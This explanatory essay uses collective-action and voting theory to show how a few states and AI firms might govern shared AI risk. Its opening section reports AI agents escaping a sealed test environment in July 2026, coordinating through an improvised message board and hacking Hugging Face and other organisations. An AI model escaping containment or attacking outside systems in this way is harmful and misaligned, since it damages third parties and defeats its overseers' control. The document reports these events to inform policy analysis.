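# How a few states and firms can govern a shared risk together

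## Why a few states and firms would take joint responsibility for a risk

A risk is shared when it could harm every member of a group and each member's conduct can raise or lower it. The members have taken joint responsibility when they owe the duty to manage that risk as a group, whether or not each of them is also answerable for the whole duty. States have done this for fisheries, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and companies have done it for oil spills. Since the summer of 2026, governments and AI companies have been arguing about whether to do the same for advanced AI.

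An event in July 2026 set off much of that argument. OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step) on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. About 1,200 agents, by the law firm Holland & Knight's count, escaped the test's sealed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report. They also got into the systems of a Modal Labs customer and a user's account at another service, which OpenAI did not name.

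Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. It had already gone to law enforcement, and OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

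OpenAI alone decided to let the evaluation run. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. A month earlier, another OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Hugging Face had no part in any of this but bore much of the damage.

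The incident also affected OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs because of the incident and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported. The earliest breach dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that this breach had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the company did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Meta found similar cases. Holland & Knight describe the Hugging Face attack as the first verifiable loss of control of this kind at a major AI laboratory, although Anthropic's undetected April breach may have come earlier. Some of the harm to Anthropic and Meta came from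 the exposure of their own failures, so OpenAI can hardly be blamed for it. But they did not control the timing, and by mid-September the heads of several competing laboratories were publicly calling for AI development to slow down.

### Externalities, public goods and free riding

An example with invented numbers shows why parties in this position tend to take too little care. Four companies each keep a warehouse on the same dock. Each warehouse has a 2% chance per year of starting a fire, and any fire burns down all four, costing each company 800. Sprinklers cost 30 a year per warehouse. The example assumes that sprinklers prevent fires from starting in the warehouse where they are installed, and it ignores the small chance of two fires in one year.

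One company's sprinklers then save each of the four companies 2% of 800, or 16 a year, for a total of 64. The sprinklers cost 30, so the group gains overall. But the company that buys them pays the full 30 and saves only 16, while the other 48 goes to its neighbours. Economists call an effect on people who had no part in the decision an *externality*. It can be a benefit, like the 48, or a harm, like a fire that spreads from a warehouse without sprinklers.

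Here is what one company gains in a year, compared with a dock on which nobody has sprinklers:

| | It buys sprinklers | It does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| The other three buy | 64 − 30 = 34 | 48 |
| None of the others buy | 16 − 30 = −14 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the company is 14 better off not buying. If all four reason this way, each ends up with 0 when it could have had 34. A company that benefits from the others' precautions while skipping its own is *free riding*. It gains by doing so here because the dock's safety is a *public good*, meaning that nobody can keep a company on the dock from benefiting, and one company's benefit leaves no less for the rest.

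An agreement among the four companies would fix that, but it would not necessarily protect anyone else. If there were houses behind the dock and sprinklers cost 70, even four perfectly cooperative companies would decline, since they would pay 70 to save 64. If the householders would save another 20, the purchase would be worth making for everyone taken together (84 saved for 70 spent), but the householders have no vote. In July 2026 Hugging Face was in roughly the householders' position. A pact among AI developers can stop them from free riding on each other and still leave outsiders with too little protection, which is one reason governments and courts come up often in what follows.

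The dock example also leaves out competition. An AI developer that slows down alone may well lose customers to its rivals, whereas a company on the dock does not lose customers to its neighbour by fitting sprinklers. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists domestic and global competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing for very large stock market listings, though OpenAI has since postponed its own beyond this year. A developer therefore loses more by taking precautions alone than by taking them together with its rivals. This makes the temptation to wait for the others stronger than on the dock, and an agreement that covers all the rivals more valuable.

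### Olson's argument about small groups

The standard account of when a group overcomes free riding is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the American economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that people with a common interest generally will not act on it unless the group is small, they are compelled to, or those who contribute get a reward that others do not. Many earlier writers had assumed that a group would act on a common interest much as one person acts on a private interest.

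His test for a single member is short. Let $V$ be the value of the good to the whole group, $C$ its cost, and $F_i$ the fraction of the value that goes to member $i$. Member $i$ will pay for the good alone if

$$F_i V > C.$$

On the original dock, $V = 64$ and $C = 30$, so a company will buy sprinklers on its own only if it gets more than 30/64 of the benefit, or about 47%. Each company gets 25%, so none buys them.

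Suppose instead that one company keeps the valuable stock and would lose 2,000 in a fire, while the other three would lose 400 each. The total at stake is still 3,200, and a set of sprinklers still saves the group 64 a year. But the large company's share of that saving is now 62.5%, or 40 a year, which is more than the 30 a set costs. It will fit sprinklers in its own warehouse and, if the neighbours agree, in theirs too, since four sets cost it 120 a year and save it 160. The three small companies pay nothing and save 32 each. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" and remarked that it lets the small exploit the great.

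Even a privileged group buys too little protection. If sprinklers cost 45, the large company would not buy them, because it considers only its own benefit of 40, although the group as a whole would still gain.

In the equal group, where nobody will pay alone, the number of companies also affects whether they notice who hasn't paid. Four companies can see which of them has no sprinklers, and each can make its own purchase depend on the others'. Olson thought a group of this size might or might not supply the good, and would need some agreement or organisation to do so. Among four thousand companies, nobody notices one without sprinklers. Olson called such a group "latent" and expected it to supply nothing without compulsion or private rewards. Organising thousands of members also costs more than organising four.

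Olson also expected small groups to do better because each member's fraction of the benefit shrinks as more members join. This argument has held up less well. John Chamberlin in 1974, and Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell in 1988, pointed out that it works only if a fixed benefit is divided among more people. If a fifth warehouse joins the dock with 800 of its own at stake, a set of sprinklers becomes worth 80 to the group, but the company that buys it still gets back 16, so its incentive is unchanged. The critics seem to be right about goods like safety, which one member can enjoy without leaving less for the others. The small-group argument still holds in that a few parties can watch and bargain with each other, and a group may include a member with a large enough stake to act first.

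The AI developers seem to have such a member, and so to be a privileged group, only for precautions that are a light burden. For heavier ones they look like the four equal warehouses. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would follow. OpenAI also paused some of its work after July and delayed Astra, its next model, without waiting for anyone. This is limited evidence of public spirit, because the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets there, and a company will usually act to protect itself. A general slowdown in making models more capable would be a heavier burden, and the Associated Press found that the industry's proposals for one depended on collaboration between rivals and to some extent on government regulation.

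### Deciding together

A *minilateral arrangement* is cooperation among the few parties that matter most to a problem, instead of among all states. Decisions are easier to reach with few members, but the members still need a rule for what counts as a decision.

*Unanimity* requires every member to vote for a decision, while *consensus* requires only that no member formally objects. If three warehouse companies vote to make sprinklers compulsory and the fourth says nothing, the proposal fails under unanimity but passes under consensus. If the fourth objects, the proposal fails under both, and the fourth has used a *veto*, the power of one member to block a decision the others want.

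The value of a veto depends on the *default*, meaning what happens if the group decides nothing. On the dock, the default is that each company does as it likes, so a veto protects the company that would rather not pay. If the landlord's leases instead barred everyone from storing goods until all four companies agreed on fire precautions, the same voting rule would protect the most cautious company, and the careless one would have to persuade it. Among AI developers, the default at present is mostly of the first kind. Without an agreement, each developer goes on training models at its own pace, subject to whatever its own government requires.

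Joint responsibility is separate from the voting rule. The four companies might jointly promise the landlord to keep the dock safe, and agree that each owes a quarter of any damage. Or they might agree that the landlord can recover the whole sum from whichever company has the money. Both count as joint responsibility as defined above, but they give the members very different reasons to watch each other.

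### States and firms as parties

A state can pass a law requiring every company in its territory to take a precaution. It can also bind itself to other states by treaty, but no court above it can force it to comply. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and enforcing a judgment falls to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. In 1986 the court held that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Powerful states do keep many of their treaties, but usually for reasons other than fear of a court.

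Firms are in almost the opposite position to states. A court can enforce a contract between two companies and award damages for breaking it, and statutes bind them without their consent. For example, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without needing its consent. But the law limits what firms may promise each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement between rival laboratories to slow down could count as a restriction of output. If a court classed it as a "naked" restriction, with no purpose beyond limiting production, it would hold the agreement illegal without weighing its effects, and Holland & Knight thinks a safety rationale would be unlikely to save it. For other collaborations, courts weigh the benefits to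 competition against the harms. By Holland & Knight's reasoning, rivals who invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable face much less legal risk than rivals who agree to slow down. This is a law firm's advice to clients, and a court could disagree, but a general counsel would take the risk seriously.

States and firms can each make up for some of the other's limits. A legislature can order all the laboratories in its country to do what they may not lawfully agree among themselves to do. A government that promises another government how AI systems will behave is mostly promising how private companies will behave, and it needs law or the companies' cooperation to keep that promise. An arrangement of only states or only firms will therefore tend to lack some power that it needs.

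### The parties in late 2026

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The United States has only a few. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on AI safety, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that all six met officials on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. Nvidia matters mainly because it supplies the chips the others use to train their models. The six also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to *EUA* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not part of the accord.

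Among governments, the United States and China matter most. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* calls them the world's two leading AI powers and lists the risks that concern both: attacks on infrastructure, help with building biological weapons, and agents out of control. (US officials now use "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI in general, not a system that surpasses humans.) The same article describes how the Hugging Face problem could arise between states. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also hacked an Australian government data portal. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. Hugging Face went at least five days without a public answer about who had attacked it, and two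 nuclear powers might have to make decisions much faster than that.

The Chinese side worries about this too. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, an Arabic version of an opinion column on what the West has missed about AI safety in China, Sacks describes a September report linked to China's internet regulator. The report covers risks ranging from attacks on energy and transport to catastrophic loss of control over AI, and it calls for evaluations before deployment. Sacks also describes a minister of state security whose published concern was the threat to the Communist Party. Both concerns are presumably sincere, but only the risks in the report give Beijing and Washington much to agree on.

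Other governments have so far aligned with one of the two. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that in November the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It also reported the response of a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, who said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The US-led group is a minilateral arrangement, but it addresses theft, smuggling and economic coercion, which are largely separate from the risk that a member loses control of its own AI systems.

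The two leading powers have less in place between them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, their presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that this would not affect their competition for supremacy in AI. They had also agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. It was not yet working in mid-November, and VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

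## Deciding who has to be in the group

By November 2026 the United States was dealing with AI through one arrangement with nine partner countries and another with China. Whether either arrangement has the right members depends on how many parties must hold back before those who do are better off, and on whether the group could still work if any one party stayed out.

### The smallest group that gains

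Suppose ten similar parties share a risk, and each can either hold back or carry on as before. Holding back lowers a party's own payoff by 1 and raises the payoff of each of the ten, itself included, by 0.3. A party that holds back alone therefore loses 0.7. If $m$ parties hold back, each of them ends up with $0.3m - 1$ and each outsider with $0.3m$.

| Parties holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
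|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 20 |

A group of four would gain by cooperating, but a group of three would lose. Four is therefore the *smallest effective group*, the fewest members whose cooperation leaves them better off even if nobody else joins. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1973) called this number $k$ in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He described the members of such a group as "resentful of the free riders", and here they have reason to be, since each outsider gains six times as much as a member.

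Adding more outsiders to this example does not change $k$. Schelling compared such cases to a lighthouse, which is worth building for the shipowners if enough of them split the cost, however many others steer by it. His opposite case was whaling, where if enough vessels hunt without limit, no number of whalers will be better off for keeping to a quota. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each outsider also takes 0.2 from each member, perhaps by winning its customers. Four members would then lose 1 each, and six would only break even. The smallest effective group rises to seven of the ten parties, or to eleven if there were twenty.

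It follows that a group can do without a particular party if all the others would still gain by joining without it. Among ten equal whalers, no single one is indispensable, because the other nine still gain. But if four of the ten merge into one large party, the remaining six only break even without it, so they need it. (Schelling allowed for size this way, treating a party with twice the influence and twice the exposure as two.) With the lighthouse numbers, the same six would gain 0.8 each and could go ahead without the large party. So whether a large party is indispensable depends on its size and on whether it can undo what the others do.

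### Who would join, and who would stay

A group can gain as a whole and still fall apart, because one member may gain more by leaving. No outside authority can stop a state from leaving. The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for *self-enforcing agreements*, which each member keeps because it gains by doing so. The usual test is that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this test to infectious disease.

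In the ten-party example (the lighthouse version), only a group of four is stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the party that left gets nothing instead of 0.2. A fifth party would get 0.5 inside the group, but it already gets 1.2 outside, so it doesn't join. In any larger group, a member can leave and the others will still cooperate. If all ten cooperate, each gains 2, but one that leaves gets 2.7.

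Four members produce a total gain of 8 out of a possible 20. With a hundred parties, the stable group would still be four, and it would produce 116 out of a possible 2,900. Barrett concluded that agreements of this kind achieve little when many countries share the resource. Large stable groups do occur in his kind of model, but mostly where cooperation brings little benefit. If restraint gave everyone 0.12 instead of 0.3, nine parties would have to take part before they gained from it. Those nine would achieve 90% of the possible gain, but the possible gain would be only 2 for all ten parties together.

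Barrett (1998) later argued that the difficulty of deterring free riders limits international cooperation more than the difficulty of making members comply does. Strict inspections don't apply to a country that never signed the treaty.

These results depend heavily on how the parties expect each other to react. In Barrett's test, a member considers only what happens immediately after it leaves, but a more farsighted member would consider how far the group will eventually shrink. Suppose eight of the ten are cooperating and getting 1.4 each. If one leaves, the remaining seven get 1.1 each, which is less than the 1.2 they would each get outside a group of four. If they expect the group to shrink to four, members will keep leaving until it does, and the party that left first will end up with 1.2. If it had foreseen this, it would have stayed. Farsighted parties can therefore sustain a group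 of eight, with a total gain of 16. Vosooghi, an economist at KU Leuven, found similarly in a much richer model of climate policy that countries can sustain much larger coalitions than the standard test allows when they anticipate the consequences of joining or leaving.

It's hard to say which assumption suits governments better. A government that faces an election next year may not look eight moves ahead. But states also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them reasons to cooperate that are absent from a one-time choice. Four is probably best read as what the parties can manage if they are shortsighted and have no other leverage over each other.

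### Risks that depend on the weakest or the best member

The ten-party example adds up everyone's restraint, so one party's effort can replace another's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in the 1980s that many shared goods do not work like this. If $x_i$ is the effort of party $i$, the protection everyone gets might instead be the smallest effort ($\min x_i$) or the largest ($\max x_i$).

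The weakest member determines how well a sea wall protects everyone. If each owner on a low coast builds the stretch in front of their own house, water comes in at the lowest stretch and floods them all, so the group needs every owner, including the one with the smallest house. A vaccine is closer to the opposite case. Once the best laboratory has a vaccine that works, a weaker one from a second laboratory adds little, so one capable member can be enough, provided the others get access to its vaccine.

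The temptation to free ride also differs. A homeowner whose neighbours have all built two metres of wall gains nothing by building one metre, because the flood will reach his house too. He worries that somebody else will build too low and waste his money. With the vaccine, every laboratory would like another to pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding where the weakest contribution set the result and the most where the best one did. Their players moved in turn, so a later player could respond to an earlier one, but governments and companies often have to decide without knowing what the others have actually done.

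Theft of AI models mostly follows the pattern of the sea wall. If five developers have models of similar ability and four guard theirs well, a thief who wants any one of the five will try the fifth. Misuse is similar, because a person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that is capable enough and lacks safeguards. In both cases, though, a careless developer far behind the frontier hardly matters, because its models can't do the dangerous thing yet.

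Loss of control is less clear-cut. Each developer adds its own chance of an accident, like the warehouses on the dock. Five developers with a 1% chance each per year have a combined chance of about 5%. If one of them has a 10% chance instead, the combined chance is about 13.5%, and it would still be 10% even if the other four eliminated their own risk. An agreement that leaves out the careless developer therefore achieves little. After the events of 2026, it would be hard to say which developer that is, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all found that their own models had got into outside systems.

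Research into keeping AI systems under control looks more like the vaccine. One developer could discover a method that works and publish it, and its rivals would benefit without having contributed. But they would still have to use it, so the protection would again depend on the least careful developer.

### How long outsiders stay behind

To guard against misuse, the group needs to include every developer whose models are capable enough to be dangerous. How quickly the number of such developers grows depends largely on *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. If the leading developers keep their weights private and agree to restrict a dangerous capability, their agreement protects the public only until an open-weight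 model has the same capability.

Estimates of that delay range from about three to eight months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Epoch's two averages are not easy to reconcile. All these estimates depend on which tests the researchers use and how they match models, and a model that does well on public tests may do worse at real work. They also predate the models involved in the July attack, so the gap may have changed.

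If the true figure is six months, an agreement among the leading closed developers to keep an attack capability from the public would delay public access by about that long. The delay could be very useful if software companies spent it fixing their products. It would be a poor basis for a permanent ban, because the members would still bear the burden of restraint after the protection had ended.

A pause in development would use up the lead. If the leaders stopped for six months and the open-weight developers carried on at the same speed, the open-weight developers would roughly catch up. They might slow down too, because they learn partly from studying the leaders' models, but this is too uncertain to rely on.

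A small group can do somewhat more about loss of control. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable systems, the few developers who build them can reduce it without everyone else's help, at least until others reach the same level. The group would need a way to admit new members within months, which is quick for diplomacy.

### Naím's case for small groups

The Venezuelan writer Moisés Naím made the best-known case for choosing members by their importance to the problem. In his 2009 *Foreign Policy* article *Minilateralism*, he argued that talks among nearly 200 countries had stopped producing results, and that governments should instead bring together the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest effect on a given problem. The number would vary, but for climate change he suggested about twenty, because that many countries produced around three quarters of the world's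 greenhouse gas emissions.

Economic models give this some support. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, which builds on Barrett's work, also recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters. In its analysis, emissions would still fall if those talks ended in two or three competing treaties. Simply dividing the UN into smaller groups would not help, because a small group has to include the parties that matter and a regional bloc may include hardly any of them.

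Naím expected the complaint that small groups are undemocratic. He answered that the excluded countries suffer from deadlock too, and that a deal among a few could later become the basis for a wider one. The Copenhagen climate conference tested this a few months after his article appeared. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of an accord among themselves and presented it to the full conference. Several countries that had been outside the room objected, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu. The conference worked by consensus, so it could only "take note" of the text. Many other countries later associated themselves with the accord, which is some evidence for Naím, but negotiating it in a small group had provoked objections that kept the conference from adopting it.

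The political scientist Robyn Eckersley objected in 2012 that a club of large emitters lets the countries that cause most of the harm make the decisions and excludes those with the most to lose. Tuvalu, for example, produces almost no emissions and could lose much of its land to the sea. Eckersley still thought negotiations among nearly 200 countries were unwieldy, and proposed a small council with seats for the most vulnerable, the most responsible and the most capable countries.

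Her objection largely applies to AI too. Hugging Face suffered the July attack, and Australia's government had an AI agent in its data portal, but neither controls a frontier developer. A group chosen purely by Naím's rule would probably leave both out. Naím is right that adding them would slow agreement, and giving them vetoes could prevent it. But they could have seats without vetoes, and a group that hears from the people it might harm is less likely to reject a precaution because only outsiders would suffer without it.

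### A group of allies, or one that includes the rival

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative behind the November declaration, is small, but Naím's rule alone did not determine its membership. It began in December 2025 with the stated aim of reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to apply pressure. VOA reported that the State Department said at the time it did not mean to isolate any one country. India became the tenth signatory in February, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

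Even so, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November carried only the ten signatures from February. Anews reported that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration, in which the signatories call each other "aligned partners" and agree to protect technologies that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage. They do not name China. They propose five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants were still discussing what these groups could deliver over the following six months. The declaration does not oblige signatories to test or restrain AI systems built on their own territory.

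A group of allies makes sense for guarding technology against theft or unwanted transfer. The rival does not need to be a member, because it is one of the parties the group wants to guard against. A missing ally is a bigger problem. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. If every other country in the group agreed to stop selling chip-making equipment to China and the Netherlands did not, China could keep buying much of what it needed from ASML.

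The Dutch government does not fully share Washington's view on this. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reported in December that the Netherlands and France strongly oppose a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is not among the ten signatories either.

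Misuse and loss of control call for a different group, one that includes China. Without China, the group cannot stop people from downloading Chinese open-weight models, and it will have less control over accidents as Chinese developers approach the frontier.

China objected to exclusive groupings the day after the declaration. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, the spokesperson also called AI "a shared asset of humanity". In June, she had said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major powers, according to Global Times' *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers* (2026).

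This is the usual objection from an excluded state, but unlike most excluded states, China is powerful enough to organise a group of its own, and it has done so. On 16 July it signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, at a ceremony with representatives from 29 countries. The next day, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*. Many of those countries have no prospect of being invited to Pax Silica. China has also been negotiating directly with the United States, so it evidently accepts small groups when it belongs to them.

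Allies that agreed to restrain their own AI development would have to decide how much restraint to commit to without China. Schelling noticed that a coalition can be "too large" to attract the parties still outside. In the lighthouse version of the ten-party example, suppose six allies promise to hold back whatever happens, and a single rival counts as the other four parties. The rival gets 1.8 per party by staying out and 2 by joining, so it has a reason to join. If there are seven allies and the rival counts as three parties, it gets 2.1 per party by staying out and still gets 2 by joining, so it has a reason to stay out. The allies would do better to make some of their restraint conditional on the rival's.

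## Choosing the decision rule

A group must decide how many of its members have to agree before it acts. Five members could require all five votes (unanimity), or only that nobody formally objects (consensus). They could accept a *qualified majority*, which is a fixed share above one half, such as four of the five. They could give larger members more votes. Or they could give each member a *right to stop*, which lets any one of them halt an activity, so continuing it requires everyone's consent.

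### The two costs of a rule

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the usual way of comparing such rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. This person expects two kinds of cost. *External costs* come from what others do without the person's consent, including decisions the person voted against. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. If a decision needs $k$ votes, the external costs $E(k)$ fall and the decision-making costs $D(k)$ rise as $k$ increases. The person picks the $k$ that minimizes $E(k) + D(k)$.

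This table uses invented numbers for a group of five. The last two columns repeat the sum for a minor decision, where losing a vote does a tenth of the harm, and for a grave one, where it does five times the harm.

| Votes needed | Harm from losing votes | Effort of agreeing | Total | Total, minor decision | Total, grave decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 41 | **5** | 201 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 27 | 5.4 | 123 |
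| 3 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 7.2 | 66 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | **15** | 11.4 | 31 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | **30** |

Requiring four votes is the least burdensome rule for the ordinary decision. The group should let any member make the minor decision and require unanimity for the grave one. Buchanan and Tullock likewise concluded that a group should use several rules, with near-unanimity for decisions that could take away members' established rights. They found no reason in the model to favor a simple majority over other rules.

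*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that presents the model, explains why the effort jumps from 11 to 30 at the last step. If four votes are enough, the others can go ahead without a member who demands too much. If all five are necessary, each member can withhold its consent to try to claim most of the gain. Some of the resulting loss comes from good bargains that never happen.

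Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, tested whether people choose rules in this way. They put 85 participants into 17 groups of five, and each group picked a point on a grid. Participants lost more money the further the group's point was from their own ideal point, and the group paid a fee for each vote its proposer collected. Before each of nine rounds, the groups saw both prices and chose how many votes a decision would need. Participants wanted an average of about 2.2 votes when distance was cheap and votes were expensive, and about 3.7 when distance was expensive and votes were cheap, but no group chose unanimity in any round.

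The shift from 2.2 to 3.7 is decent evidence for the model. The rejection of unanimity is weaker evidence against vetoes, because everyone earned nothing in a round without agreement, and the most anyone could lose was that round's US$30. A government deciding whether to let others restrict its AI industry has more to lose from a bad decision and may be comfortable with no decision.

Unanimity slows groups down. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found more costly delay under unanimity than under majority rule, in both small and large groups. They had expected a greater difference in large groups but did not find one. Keeping a group small therefore makes agreement easier under either rule, but it does not remove the extra delay that comes with a veto.

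Sometimes the delay benefits the group. Suppose three members can share 80 now or 90 next year, and each expects 30 on average from waiting. Under majority rule, the member making the proposal can offer 30 to one colleague, keep 50 and give the third nothing. Both accept, and the group loses 10. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give 30 to each of the others and would keep only 20, so it prefers to wait. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) describes Eraslan and Merlo's general result that unanimity is efficient in this kind of bargaining, while majority rule may not be. The result applies when the gains may grow. If a danger gets worse while the group waits, the delay only hurts the group.

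Buchanan and Tullock's person does not know which side of future votes they will be on, so they have no reason to prefer a rule that favours one side. Real founders may know, and the two economists acknowledged that their account fails where members can foresee permanent coalitions and one coalition is already dominant. The leading AI developer can predict that others will often ask it to slow down, and China can predict how a group of American allies would vote. Such members will judge a rule by the decisions they expect from it. They may insist on a veto as a condition of joining, even if the group as a whole would do better with a rule requiring four votes out of five.

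### What another veto does

Buchanan and Tullock's two costs do not tell a group which proposals could actually pass. The political scientist George Tsebelis worked on that question. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. If $W_i$ is the set of changes that player $i$ prefers to the status quo, then only the changes in all of these sets can pass:

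$$W = W_1 \cap W_2 \cap \dots \cap W_n.$$

Adding another veto player means intersecting $W$ with one more set. The result can be the same as before or smaller, but never larger.

Suppose developers now test each new model for two weeks before release, and two companies, A and B, must agree on any change. A would like six weeks and B ten, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. A will accept anything from two to ten weeks, because both limits are four weeks from its ideal. By the same reasoning, B will accept anything from two to eighteen weeks, so the two companies can agree on anything from two to ten.

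A third company that wants eight weeks would accept anything from two to fourteen, so giving it a veto changes nothing. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", because its ideal lies between those of the existing veto players. A company that wants three weeks would accept only two to four, so its veto would shrink the range of possible agreements to those lengths. A company that wants one week would veto any increase.

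So the number of vetoes matters less than how much the members who hold them disagree. Ten allies with similar views could still agree on a great deal if each had a veto, but giving a veto to a single rival with very different views could leave them with almost nothing to agree on. The outcome also depends on who drafts the proposal. In the two-company case, A would propose six weeks if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, while B could get almost ten if it made the offer instead.

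Tsebelis's main historical example is the European Community. The Luxembourg compromise, an understanding among its governments, had made unanimity the norm in their Council of Ministers. In 1987, the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting for much of the Council's work. Hundreds of laws followed, and the members completed the single market within five years. The voting change probably explains much of this, but the same governments had just agreed to the Act because they wanted a single market, so they might have passed a fair number of those laws anyway.

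Whether it is good to have fewer possible changes depends, as Tsebelis points out, on whether the status quo is worth keeping.

### How often five members agree

Suppose five members each approve a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of each other. All five approve with probability

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If five members each independently approve 90% of proposals, 59% pass under unanimity and about two in five are rejected. The chance that exactly four approve is $5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.33$, so 92% pass if four votes are enough. By simple majority, 99% pass. With ten members, only 35% would pass under unanimity.

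Consensus does somewhat better if some unconvinced members abstain instead of objecting. If half of them abstain, each member objects with probability 0.05, and about 77% of proposals pass.

A voting threshold can be higher in practice than on paper. Some bodies require the votes of more than half of all members, including those who are absent. Tsebelis calculates that a proposal then needs two thirds of those present if a quarter of the members stay away, and all of those present if half stay away. Members can therefore quietly block a proposal by not turning up.

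*Weighted votes* give some members more say, usually because they pay more or have more at stake. But a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose five members have 35, 30, 25, 5 and 5 votes, and a decision needs 51. Any two of the three large members can pass it, and the two small ones can never change the result. The large members have equal influence despite their different weights. If a decision needs 70 votes instead, nothing can pass without the largest member, because the other four have only 65 between them. The International Monetary Fund works like this for its most important decisions. They need 85% of the votes, and the United States has over 15%, so it alone among the members can block them. (The satellite organisation Intelsat also weighted its votes, and a later section describes how.)

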